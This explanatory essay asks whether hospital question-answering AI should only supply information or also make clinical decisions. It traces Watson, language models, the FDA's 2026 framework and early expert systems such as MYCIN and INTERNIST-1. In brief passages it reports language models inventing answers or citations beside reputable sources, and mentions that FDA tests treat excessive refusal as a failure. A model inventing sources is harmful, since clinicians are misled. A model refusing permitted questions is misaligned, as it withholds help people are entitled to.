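# Should hospital question-answering AI make clinical decisions or only supply information?

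## What medical question-answering systems are and how they work

A medical question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer rather than a list of documents. The answer may be a fact about a drug or a judgement about one patient. Hospitals therefore have to decide what role to give the system, from looking things up for a clinician to making the diagnosis or prescription itself. Most of today's systems run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The argument over the systems' role is older than language models, and much of it goes back to IBM's Watson.

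On 14 January 2011 Watson beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, after almost four years of work by a team led by Ferrucci (2013). The match aired a month later, and Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported final scores of $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced a research agreement with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, to apply the system to medicine, and the partners expected to sell a first product within two years. IBM and Nuance's announcement, *IBM to Collaborate with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology* (2011), described two rather different jobs without distinguishing between them: finding facts buried in the medical literature, and helping a doctor determine the most likely diagnosis and the treatment options.

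### The DeepQA pipeline, with one medical question

DeepQA, the software inside Watson, combines more than 100 techniques for reading questions, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe its steps in *Building Watson*. The steps are easiest to follow with an example. In *Clinical Decision Support*, a talk he gave as a chief medical scientist at IBM, Kohn (2012) asked what condition has red eye, pain, inflammation, blurred vision, floating spots and sensitivity to light. The question and the final ranking come from Kohn, while the details in between are illustrations of the general design.

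DeepQA first analyses the question. It looks for the word that names the type of answer wanted, here "condition", so a drug or a part of the eye would be the wrong type. It also picks out the six findings to search for. If a question has several parts, the program can split it and answer each part separately.

The program then searches its stored sources broadly and extracts candidate answers from the passages it finds. For the red eye, these would include uveitis (inflammation of the eye's middle layer), iritis (inflammation of the iris) and keratitis (inflammation of the cornea), and perhaps a steroid eye drop mentioned in the same textbook paragraph. Watson produced several hundred candidates for each question. The IBM team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates about 85 percent of the time. This step favours quantity over quality because later steps can't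 add a right answer that is missing from the list. The program then uses quick tests to pick roughly 100 candidates for closer examination. The eye drop would probably fail these tests because it is not a condition.

For each surviving candidate, the program searches again for passages that contain both the candidate and the terms of the question. More than 50 scoring components then rate how well those passages support the candidate. One weak method is to count shared words. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a question asking who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, for which the search returns the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Word-matching rates Ford and Nixon about equally. To score Nixon higher, a component must work out who did what to whom. In the eye example, passages on keratitis would match the pain, the redness and the sensitivity to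 light, but few would mention floating spots.

Finally, DeepQA merges candidates that are different names for the same thing, ranks the rest and gives each a confidence score. The weights used in the ranking come from training on questions with known answers. Kohn's ranking was uveitis 91 percent, iritis 48 percent and keratitis 29 percent. These add up to 168 percent, so they cannot be shares of a single total probability. Merging is harder in medicine than in a quiz because diagnoses can overlap, as iritis is a form of uveitis.

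Confidence mattered at *Jeopardy!* because a wrong answer costs money and a player may stay silent. IBM's team therefore measured precision, the share of correct answers among the questions the system chose to answer. With a confidence threshold $t$,

$$\text{precision}(t) = \frac{\text{correct answers with confidence} \geq t}{\text{all answers with confidence} \geq t}.$$

A system that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all can reach 80 percent precision by answering only the 50 it is most confident about, provided its confidence scores rank all 40 correct answers first. If the scores carry no information, precision stays at 40 percent however many questions it answers. By 2010 Watson was answering about 70 percent of quiz questions with about 85 percent precision. IBM's previous system, after four weeks of adaptation to the quiz, got 13 percent right when it answered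 every question.

The threshold protects against wrong answers only when the system can decline to answer. Every player has to answer in the last round of *Jeopardy!*, and Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "US Cities". Misra (2012), in *IBM's Watson Decides to Try Its Hand at Oncology*, took this as a warning that a medical version would sometimes make errors that a first-year student would catch.

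A high confidence score also applies only to the question as entered. *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (Nosowitz, 2011) describes a demonstration in which the leading answer was again uveitis at first. As the presenters added findings, it changed to Behçet's disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and then to Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, at 73 percent confidence. Both diseases can cause uveitis, so the first answer was not exactly false, but it would have been a poor basis for treatment because Lyme disease needs antibiotics.

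### How the medical version performed

IBM and its university partners adapted Watson to medicine in three ways, according to slides by one of the people who helped train it, on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's website. They added medical textbooks, guidelines and journals to its sources, added components that recognise medical terms, and retrained its confidence scores on medical questions. For the retraining, they used 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition of the American College of Physicians, and they tested the system on 188 new ones. A typical question is which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the answer is APC).

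Some medical questions resemble those on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci and colleagues explained the show's rules with a question about which drug relieves the symptoms of attention deficit disorder with relatively few side effects. The answer, they wrote, is Ritalin, and a single sentence in a single document could supply it, unlike the answer to whether a particular child should take the drug.

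Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, tested the medical version of Watson on questions about patients. One example is a 32-year-old woman with diabetes and failing kidneys, whose blood has too little haemoglobin but red cells of normal size and colour. Explaining her anaemia requires knowing that the kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the making of red cells, and that a lack of it causes this type of anaemia. Often no single document contains the whole chain of facts, so the IBM team built WatsonPaths, which breaks the case into small factual questions, puts each to Watson and joins the answers in a graph. They compared Watson, WatsonPaths and a simple keyword search on 500 unseen multiple-choice questions from medical examination materials, leaving out questions that needed an image.

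| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, medical version | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored about 19.8 percent on the full set of questions. Watson scored twice that but was still wrong more often than right. Language models have since far outscored it on examination questions, but the reasons for its errors remain instructive. According to Lally and colleagues, Watson did well when one phrase pointed strongly to the diagnosis and worse when a second finding ruled out what the first suggested. Irrelevant detail, which real patient records are full of, also lowered the right answer's score in long questions.

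### How a language model answers

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers run a very large body of text through the program and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. They then train it further on example answers and human ratings so that it responds usefully to questions. Whatever the model retains from textbooks and journals is spread across its parameters. It does not choose from a list of candidate answers, and in its basic form it has no documents to search.

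Given a question $q$, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

A language model estimates how probable a text is given the question, not how probable it is that the text is true, whereas DeepQA's confidence score came from training against right and wrong answers. The difference may matter little for common subjects such as uveitis, which thousands of documents describe correctly, because the likely continuation is also the right one. For a rarely used drug, a wrong dose can be just as probable as the right one. A model can also cite an article that doesn't exist, with plausible authors and a real journal. Researchers usually call such an invented answer a hallucination. Training can make hallucinations rarer and make the model decline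 to answer more often. Many recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes, but without an outside source the correction draws on the same parameters as the mistake. A model without search also lacks any guideline published after its training.

The usual remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, a search program finds the most relevant passages in a chosen collection, such as a hospital's own protocols and current guidelines, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then predicts its answer from both, often citing each passage it used. This partly meets a need that Eric Brown of IBM described in eWeek's *IBM Research Shows Off Two New Watson-Related Medical Projects*. He said that quiz viewers may not care how Watson reached its answer, but doctors will want to know its sources and its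 logic.

Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent answers, but it introduces other errors. The right passage may be missing, either because the collection lacks it or because the search ranked it too low. The model should then report that it found nothing, but some models answer from what they learned in training, and the clinician gets an invented answer with a reputable source cited beside it. The model may also misread a passage it did retrieve, for example by applying an adult dose to a child or dropping the words "except in pregnancy". A clinician who opens the source can catch a misreading, but a missing passage is harder to notice because the answer doesn't show that anything was left out.

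DeepQA also made errors, which Kohn sorted by the stage at which they arose, such as a missing source, a failed search, a right answer that never became a candidate, or a right answer with too low a score. Because DeepQA took its answers from stored text and databases, its wrong answers were typically real things, such as Toronto. An invented reference cites an article that does not exist, and checking only whether an answer is the right type of thing will not reveal this.

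### The parts of a clinical decision

Answering a question is only one step in a patient's care, and another of Kohn's cases includes nearly all the steps. A 58-year-old woman went to her doctor after several days of dizziness, poor appetite, thirst and frequent urination. She had also had a fever, and food stuck when she swallowed. The doctor gathered findings by asking about pain and cough (she had neither) and testing her urine, which showed signs of infection. The next step is the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. When Kohn entered the case into Watson's diagnostic models in portions, influenza, urinary infection and diabetes each ranked first at some point, depending on how much of the record he had entered.

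The next part is choosing tests, in her case a urine culture, followed by choosing a treatment, which was an antibiotic and plenty of fluids. Ordering the treatment, here by prescription, is a separate step that puts the judgement into effect. The last part is follow-up. Three days later her fever had gone and the culture had confirmed an infection that the antibiotic could treat, but she was still weak and dizzy. Her systolic blood pressure was 120 lying down and 84 standing. The first diagnosis was right but did not explain everything, so other diagnoses had to be considered again.

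A question-answering system can help most directly in the middle of this sequence, when written findings have to be turned into a list of diagnoses, a test or a treatment. At the start, it depends on what others have asked, measured and recorded. A program can suggest taking the blood pressure again while the patient is standing, and Kohn claimed that Watson could identify missing information, but a person has to take the measurement. This dependence is less visible in examination questions, because their writers have already gathered the findings and left out most irrelevant details.

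Hospital systems work from patient records that no editor has checked. According to the NIST slides, when IBM and the US Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed the department's electronic records, they found notes full of text that doctors had copied from earlier notes, inconsistent abbreviations, and problem lists that every physician added to but few deleted from. Some lists contradicted themselves, and parts of a patient's history were in other hospitals' records. A language model handles free text and abbreviations far better than the search tools of 2011 did, but it still cannot tell from an outdated entry alone that the problem went away years ago. It can place an order only if the hospital connects it to the ordering software, and it has information about how the patient fared only if it receives the later results.

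### Two positions

The narrow view is that the system should supply information and leave decisions to the clinician. As Kohn said in 2012, "Watson does not make a diagnosis." Supporters of this view argue that errors are inevitable and that the clinician, who is with the patient, can notice what the record leaves out.

On the wide view, a system whose judgement is at least as good as the available clinicians' should make some decisions itself, with or without a clinician's review. Misra reported in 2012 that some people already considered certain areas of medicine "ripe for takeover". IBM was then still presenting Watson as an assistant and had not yet released Watson for Oncology, its product for cancer treatment. Supporters of the wide view argue that clinicians also make errors and cause delays, and that patients suffer when a better judgement goes unused.

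## The steps between supplying information and making a decision

Kohn denied that Watson made diagnoses, but the program could produce a ranked list of eye conditions with one far ahead of the rest. A supporter of the narrow view might call that list information, while a critic might call it effectively a diagnosis. To settle the question, we need to define the roles a system can have.

A hospital can give a question-answering system one of four roles. In the information role, the system supplies facts, sources or a risk estimate but recommends nothing. In the advisory role, it recommends a diagnosis, test or treatment for a particular patient, and a clinician decides. In supervised action, the system makes the diagnosis, prescription or order itself, and a clinician reviews it. In autonomous action, these take effect without a clinician's review. Supervised and autonomous action are both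 decision-making roles, because the system's judgement is the decision unless someone stops it.

| Role | Is the output about this patient? | Does it tell someone what to do? | What happens if nobody intervenes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sometimes | No | Nothing |
| Advisory | Yes | Yes, as a recommendation | Nothing |
| Supervised action | Yes | Yes, as an order that a clinician reviews | The order stands |
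| Autonomous action | Yes | Yes, as an order without review | The order stands |

An AI can supply information about a particular patient, such as their risk of stroke, without making a decision. A doctor can't look up that patient's risk in a textbook, though, so it is harder to check than a general fact such as a drug's usual dose.

The largest change is from the advisory role to supervised action, because a patient gets the treatment if a busy doctor overlooks an order already in force, but not if she overlooks a recommendation. A prescription that the system fills in completely but the doctor must sign is therefore still advice. In practice, though, a doctor who signs forty of them in a row is checking decisions rather than making them, so the difference from supervised action becomes small.

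Supervised action differs from autonomous action in that the hospital has made someone responsible for reviewing the AI's order. The order may be identical in both cases, including the dose.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the codes US doctors use in billing, makes similar distinctions in *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026. The appendix describes software whose recommendation a doctor must implement or reject, software that leaves a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action, and software whose actions begin automatically and continue until a doctor intervenes. These correspond roughly to the advisory role, supervised action and autonomous action. The AMA calls all three "autonomous", however, so a product with that label may still need a doctor's decision every time. When software acts automatically, doctors don't review each order, but the AMA still wants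 them to review how the software performs, typically over several interventions.

### One patient in all four roles

In a hypothetical case, a doctor is considering an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting, for a 72-year-old man with atrial fibrillation. This irregular heart rhythm allows clots to form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants make a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely, and the man bled from a stomach ulcer five weeks ago. His kidneys also work poorly, and some anticoagulants build up in the body when the kidneys do not clear them.

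In the information role, the system might answer a question about how poor kidney function affects the dose of a certain anticoagulant by quoting the manufacturer's instructions. That answer would be the same for any patient. If it has access to his record, it might also produce an estimate such as this one, in which the numbers are invented:

> The risk of stroke in the next year is 5 percent without an anticoagulant and 2 percent with one. The risk of serious bleeding in the next year is 3 percent without an anticoagulant and 7 percent with one.

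Treating 100 such patients would prevent three strokes and cause four serious bleeds. The doctor and patient still have to decide whether the benefit outweighs the harm, which depends on how bad a stroke or a serious bleed would be for the patient.

In the advisory role, the output might be:

> Start an anticoagulant at the reduced dose in two weeks, if an examination confirms that the ulcer has healed. Repeat the kidney tests first.

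This recommendation contains judgements that the estimate did not. It assumes that preventing strokes is worth the extra bleeding, and it specifies how long to wait and what would count as a reason not to start. The doctor can accept, change or ignore it, and the man gets no tablet until she prescribes one.

In supervised action, the system enters the prescription itself once the examination result arrives, schedules the first dose for six the next evening, and notifies the doctor. She is responsible for reviewing the prescription before then and can change or cancel it. If she does nothing, a nurse gives the tablet at six. If she hasn't read the notification by then, the man has received autonomous treatment, even though the hospital's policy describes it as supervised.

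In autonomous action, the system sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy and the nurse. It might then order kidney tests every few weeks and lower the dose if the results get worse. A committee could still review a month of its prescriptions for mistakes, but no clinician would check this one before the man took the tablet. Stopping a treatment can also be an autonomous action. If he had already been taking an anticoagulant when the ulcer bled, the system might have cancelled it, and doing so wrongly could have caused a stroke.

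### The FDA's two axes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, set out a similar scale on 18 August 2026 in the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper covers devices that use AI to generate text, images or other content. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in regulation, and does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

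The paper places each function of a device on two axes, one of which measures what the function does and how independently it does it. A law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) lists four positions on this axis, which closely match the four roles: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A score for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, is non-directive information. A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is action-directing. Functions in the two action-taking positions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

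The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The paper compares a device that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat with one that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The antibiotics carry less risk because an unnecessary course usually does limited harm, whereas a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by a bleed.

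The consequences also vary with the advice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the paper, reports that advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin is high. Wrong advice about insulin could easily do more harm than a wrong prescription for strep throat, so a hospital can't rank its systems by role alone. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the consequences are severe whatever the system's role, since wrongly withholding the drug can lead to a stroke and wrongly giving it can lead to a bleed.

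The FDA is also considering whether a function's position should depend on who uses it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable, and the paper raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. Some outputs are hard for anyone to verify. The summary on Mondaq gives measurement and signal processing as examples, which the agency may place higher on the consequences axis even though they don't recommend anything. If a program misread the man's heart tracing and reported atrial fibrillation that he didn't have, the report could lead to years of unnecessary treatment without containing any advice.

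Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers how probable a harm is and how severe. On her reading, more autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This can be written as a rough formula for the expected harm each time someone uses a system:

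$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{output is wrong}) \times P(\text{harm follows} \mid \text{output is wrong}) \times \text{severity}.$$

The activity axis concerns the middle term and the consequences axis the last one, but neither concerns the first term, how often the system is wrong. Two systems that prescribe anticoagulants without review would have the same position on the grid even if one made a mistake once in every 20 prescriptions and the other once in every 2,000. The grid can therefore help decide how much evidence a system needs, but not whether the system is good enough. The paper discusses testing and monitoring separately, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper does not specify how much scrutiny each region of the grid would require.

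### Borderline cases

The boundaries between positions on the activity axis are also uncertain. The FDA paper says the difference between non-directive and action-directing information may be a matter of degree. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the line "not self-evident" and asks for positive criteria with worked examples. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, also warns that if a small difference in category brings a large difference in regulation, manufacturers will design products to suit the boundary rather than to address the risk. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the AMA also had difficulty drawing boundaries between its billing categories. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that after more than four years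 of applications, applicants and reviewers still needed clearer boundaries, especially between software that only presents data and software that derives something new from it, such as a score.

Ranked lists are a common borderline case. For the man with atrial fibrillation, a system might list three options with suitability scores: a reduced-dose anticoagulant (88), an implanted device that closes off the part of the heart where clots form (8), and no treatment (4). Ranking treatments by how well they suit a patient amounts to recommending the top one, even without an explicit recommendation, and with a gap this wide nobody would read the list any other way. An alphabetical list of the same options without scores would only supply information.

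Lists of diagnoses are harder to classify as information or advice, because the likelihood of a disease is an estimate of fact, like the risk of a stroke. If three conditions have likelihoods of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the doctor learns what to investigate and still has to choose. If one condition has a likelihood of 97 percent and a standard treatment, the doctor has little left to choose, and the list is in effect a recommendation. No exact percentage separates information from advice. The other conditions on the list also matter, since a 3 percent chance of something dangerous may affect the choice of the next test more than a 97 percent chance of something harmless. Kohn's list for the red eye, which had a wide gap after uveitis, was closer to advice than to information.

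A risk score can easily become advice. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018) distinguishes an assistive format, which shows only a probability, from a directive one, which turns the probability into a recommendation. A score shown next to a treatment threshold falls in between. Suppose the screen shows that the man's yearly stroke risk is 5 percent and the treatment threshold is 3.3 percent. Neither number is a recommendation, but showing them together amounts to advice because the reader can see that his risk is above the threshold.

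The threshold also contains judgements that are easy to miss. Let $r$ be the share of strokes that the drug prevents, $b$ the amount it adds to the yearly risk of serious bleeding, and $w$ how bad a serious bleed is compared with a stroke. If we count only strokes and bleeds, treatment does more good than harm when the yearly stroke risk $p$ without treatment satisfies

$$p > \frac{w\,b}{r}.$$

If a drug prevents 60 percent of strokes and adds 2 percentage points of bleeding risk, and a bleed is considered as bad as a stroke, the threshold is $1 \times 2 / 0.6$, or about 3.3 percent. That may be right for an average patient. In the invented estimate for this man, however, the drug adds 4 points of bleeding risk, which raises his threshold to about 6.7 percent, above his 5 percent stroke risk. If he thinks a stroke would be twice as bad as a bleed, $w$ falls to 0.5 and his threshold returns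 to 3.3 percent. A fixed threshold on the screen would not account for his bleeding risk or for how he weighs a stroke against a bleed.

Defaults can also make it hard to tell advice from action. On an electronic admission form with thirty orders, the system might already have ticked an anticoagulant. The tick looks like advice because nothing happens until the doctor signs, but she has to sign anyway so that the patient gets his fluids and usual medicines. Her signature also orders the anticoagulant unless she notices the tick and removes it. For that order, the system has made the decision and she has to stop it. This is supervised action if she reads the whole form and close to autonomous action if she doesn't. If the system had left the box empty and put "consider an anticoagulant" beside it, its role would have been advisory, even with the same drug and dose.

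The FDA has objected to something similar in a case unrelated to AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a warning letter of 18 September 2026 to a compounding pharmacy, a business that prepares its own versions of drugs. Prescribers had to document why a patient needed the pharmacy's version instead of the approved product, and some orders gave reasons in identical words. The agency wrote that platforms offering prescribers "pre-selected menu options" cast doubt on whether such determinations are made for the individual patient. The letter concerns drug law, but the reasoning also applies to the admission form, because a signature alone is weak evidence that the signer made the decision.

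A summary that leaves something out is perhaps the hardest case. The doctor asks for a summary of the man's record and gets "Atrial fibrillation, reduced kidney function, no anticoagulant at present." This is all true, but it omits his bleed five weeks ago, maybe because he was treated at another hospital. Without that fact, starting the drug looks like the obvious next step. The summary may influence her more than a recommendation would, since a recommendation at least gives her something to question.

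It makes more sense to class summaries as information than as advice, because every summary leaves something out and nobody could tell in advance which omissions would steer a decision. This means accepting that supplying information can be dangerous. The consequences axis allows for that danger, because a doctor who reads only the summary cannot verify it, just as she could not verify a measurement.

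### What fixes the role

The wording of an output affects decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts responded to mental health crises by calling for either medical help or the police. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, but their decisions remained unbiased when the advice was a descriptive flag instead. Replacing a recommendation with a description can therefore leave the decision with the person. However, this was an online task with only two options, and people who can disregard a wrong flag can presumably disregard a right one too. There is little evidence from actual care. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* notes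 that the literature favours directive formats because they are thought to influence doctors more, but that hardly any studies had compared the two formats directly.

According to the FDA paper, adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" to an output that tells someone what to do does not make it less directive, and this seems right. If the advice to the man's doctor ended with "use your clinical judgement", it would still be advice to start an anticoagulant in two weeks.

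Whether a system supplies information or makes a decision depends on its interface as well as its wording, since a ticked box has almost no wording. The order of a list, the colour of a warning and what a signature covers also matter. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (2022) calls for research on interface features that would encourage clinicians to think more critically about AI outputs, so design could also make a system less directive.

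The roles are meant to establish who decides, but defining them by how clinicians are likely to respond would make a system's role depend on who uses it. The same risk score would be information for a cardiologist who weighs it against her own view and a decision for an exhausted junior doctor who follows it. A hospital could not say what role it had given the system without knowing who was on duty, and the role would change as staff came to trust the system more.

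The clinician's likely response to an output fits better as part of the system's risk than as part of its role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposes that the consequences axis should follow the actual path from an output to a clinical action, including whether someone reviews the output and how qualified that person is. The role can then depend on what the system presents, in words and in the interface, and on what happens if the clinician does nothing. A hospital can inspect both before it switches the system on. If its doctors later follow almost every output, the system is riskier than its role suggested, and the hospital may want to change the role or the design.

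Conversation complicates this because one system can switch roles within a minute. The man's doctor may begin by asking how the kidneys clear a drug, then ask for his bleeding risk, and finish with "So should I start it?" A direct answer to the last question is advice, even if the hospital bought the system to look things up. For this reason, the FDA is considering assessing such systems over realistic conversations. A hospital that wants the system only to supply information could have it refuse the last question or reply with the relevant guideline. But Innolitics reports that the tests in the FDA paper would count excessive refusal as a failure, along with drifting beyond the system's intended scope.

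## Earlier attempts, from expert systems to Watson for Oncology

Long before hospitals had conversational AI, developers had to decide how far a program should go in answering a doctor. In the 1970s, American researchers built the first well-known medical expert systems, programs that apply specialists' recorded knowledge to individual cases. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, diagnosed diseases across internal medicine. Both were advisory, and neither entered routine care.

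### How MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 reached their advice

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred rules. One of them held that if an organism stains Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, it is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6. The program worked backwards from its goal. To choose a treatment it needed to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that could do that, and then for rules that could establish the conditions in those rules. It put a question to the doctor only when it needed a fact that no rule could supply. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties $x$ and $y$, the combined certainty was

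$$x + y(1 - x),$$

so certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. A separate part of the program then looked for a small set of drugs that covered the likely organisms and suited the patient.

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the computer program MYCIN with nine human prescribers, who each chose drugs for the same ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford faculty members who specialised in infections.

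Eight judges each assessed ten cases, and MYCIN received 52 favourable judgements out of 80, almost the same as the best specialist's 50. The specialists' low scores are more interesting, because they mean that experts often rejected each other's prescriptions. A program that matched one expert perfectly would have looked mediocre to another. The test also covered only one disease, using cases on paper, and the judges never learned how patients would have fared on the drugs MYCIN recommended.

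INTERNIST-1 used disease profiles instead of rules. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe more than 500 profiles, which took 15 person-years to compile. Each profile lists the findings that occur in a disease, with one number for how strongly a finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. Every finding also has a number for how badly it needs an explanation in any patient. The program converted these numbers into points and scored each disease as

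$$\text{score} = E + L - A - U,$$

where $E$ is the points for findings the disease explains, $L$ a bonus for links to diseases already diagnosed, $A$ the penalty for expected findings that are absent, and $U$ the penalty for findings the disease leaves unexplained.

Suppose a man has a long history of alcoholism, jaundice, fever and the spider-shaped blood vessels that liver disease can produce in the skin. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, these add 10, 4, 1 and 10 points, or 25 in all. He still has a good appetite, which is unusual in this disease and subtracts 15 points. A minor finding that the disease doesn't explain subtracts another 6, leaving a score of 4.

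INTERNIST-1 judged the leading disease's score only against those of competitors that could explain the same findings, and it concluded the diagnosis if the lead was at least 90 points. A finding that occurs in only one disease was worth 80 points, so it was not quite enough by itself to settle the diagnosis. If the lead was smaller than 90, the program asked for more findings, and if it ran out of useful questions, it displayed the ranked list without a conclusion.

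After each diagnosis, the program set aside every finding that the disease could explain and started again on the rest. It could not withdraw a diagnosis when contradictory evidence arrived. In one case it attributed the patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the low potassium needed its own explanation, but the program never searched for one.

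To test INTERNIST-1, Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base. Of the 43 major diagnoses in those cases, INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases at a conference got 35. The program named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the treating doctors and the discussants each named 13. These results were impressive for such a simple scoring system, but the selection of cases helped, because each of the 23 excluded cases had at least one major diagnosis that the program could not have made. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. Its most common fault was misattributing findings, which it did six times.

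### The "Greek Oracle" and the alternative

Eight years later, one of INTERNIST-1's builders argued that better diagnoses would not have been enough to bring diagnostic programs into wide use. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) attributed the programs' poor uptake partly to an overambitious idea of what they should do. In the model they rejected, the doctor brings a case to the program, answers its questions and waits for a diagnosis.

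One of their reasons was practical. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a case took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes, much of it spent translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary. Few doctors needed that much help, because even in a hard case they could do part of the diagnosis themselves before getting stuck. A program that restarts the whole diagnosis is no use to a doctor who suspects lupus but can't remember which finding would best confirm it.

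The other reason, as Shortliffe summarised it in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, was that the oracle model wasted the doctor's skill in observing patients and gave the doctor too little control over how to use the program's knowledge. Shortliffe agreed, although he had built MYCIN, which worked in much the same way. A doctor may notice that a patient seems frightened of her husband, or looks much sicker than her blood tests suggest. If the program has no term for this and no question that covers it, the observation has no effect on the diagnosis.

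The argument also changes what a trial should measure. *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, a set of lecture slides (Miller, 2002), proposes testing the doctor and the program together, with the aim that the pair do better than either would alone. If a doctor diagnoses 65 percent of cases correctly and a program 60 percent, the program is useful if together they reach 75 percent. Even a program that gets 80 percent right does not help a doctor who disregards it.

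Miller, Masarie and Myers had by then turned INTERNIST-1 into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which used the same knowledge but answered narrower questions within seconds. A doctor could look up the most common findings in a disease, ask which diseases resemble gout, or enter a suspected diagnosis and see which findings made it less likely. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with infection of the heart valves first. INTERNIST-1 and QMR could both suggest a diagnosis that the doctor was free to reject, but with QMR the doctor also chose the question. The oracle argument is therefore about who runs the consultation, which is a separate issue from the four roles.

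DXplain, which Octo Barnett and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital introduced in 1986, went further in this direction. The doctor enters findings and receives a list of diseases to consider, with common and rare ones shown separately. For each disease, the program can show which findings support it and which do not fit. It has no equivalent of the 90-point lead at which INTERNIST-1 settled on one disease as its conclusion. The doctor weighs the list against everything else she has noticed about the patient.

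The usefulness of such lists was mixed. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues tested DXplain, QMR and two similar programs on 105 difficult cases. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases, but experts considered only 19 to 37 percent of the suggestions relevant. On average, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant when they saw them. A program with that record would be useless for deciding on a diagnosis, but it has some value as a reminder if the doctor has time to read past the irrelevant entries.

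Part of the case against the oracle is out of date. A language model that can read the record does not need an hour of typing, and a doctor can interrupt it with any question. INTERNIST-1 also performed worse than the conference experts, and a better program's answer would have been more worth waiting for. The point about the doctor's observations still holds, however fast the program is. Giving the doctor control had drawbacks too. Miller reports that capable doctors could not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture, and he suspects that poor training is why its sales later faltered.

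### What Watson for Oncology did

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer. IBM developed it with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. By 2019 it covered 13 types of cancer, according to OncLive, an oncology news outlet. The system needed details such as the type and stage of the cancer, earlier treatments and test results, and could process coded entries and free text.

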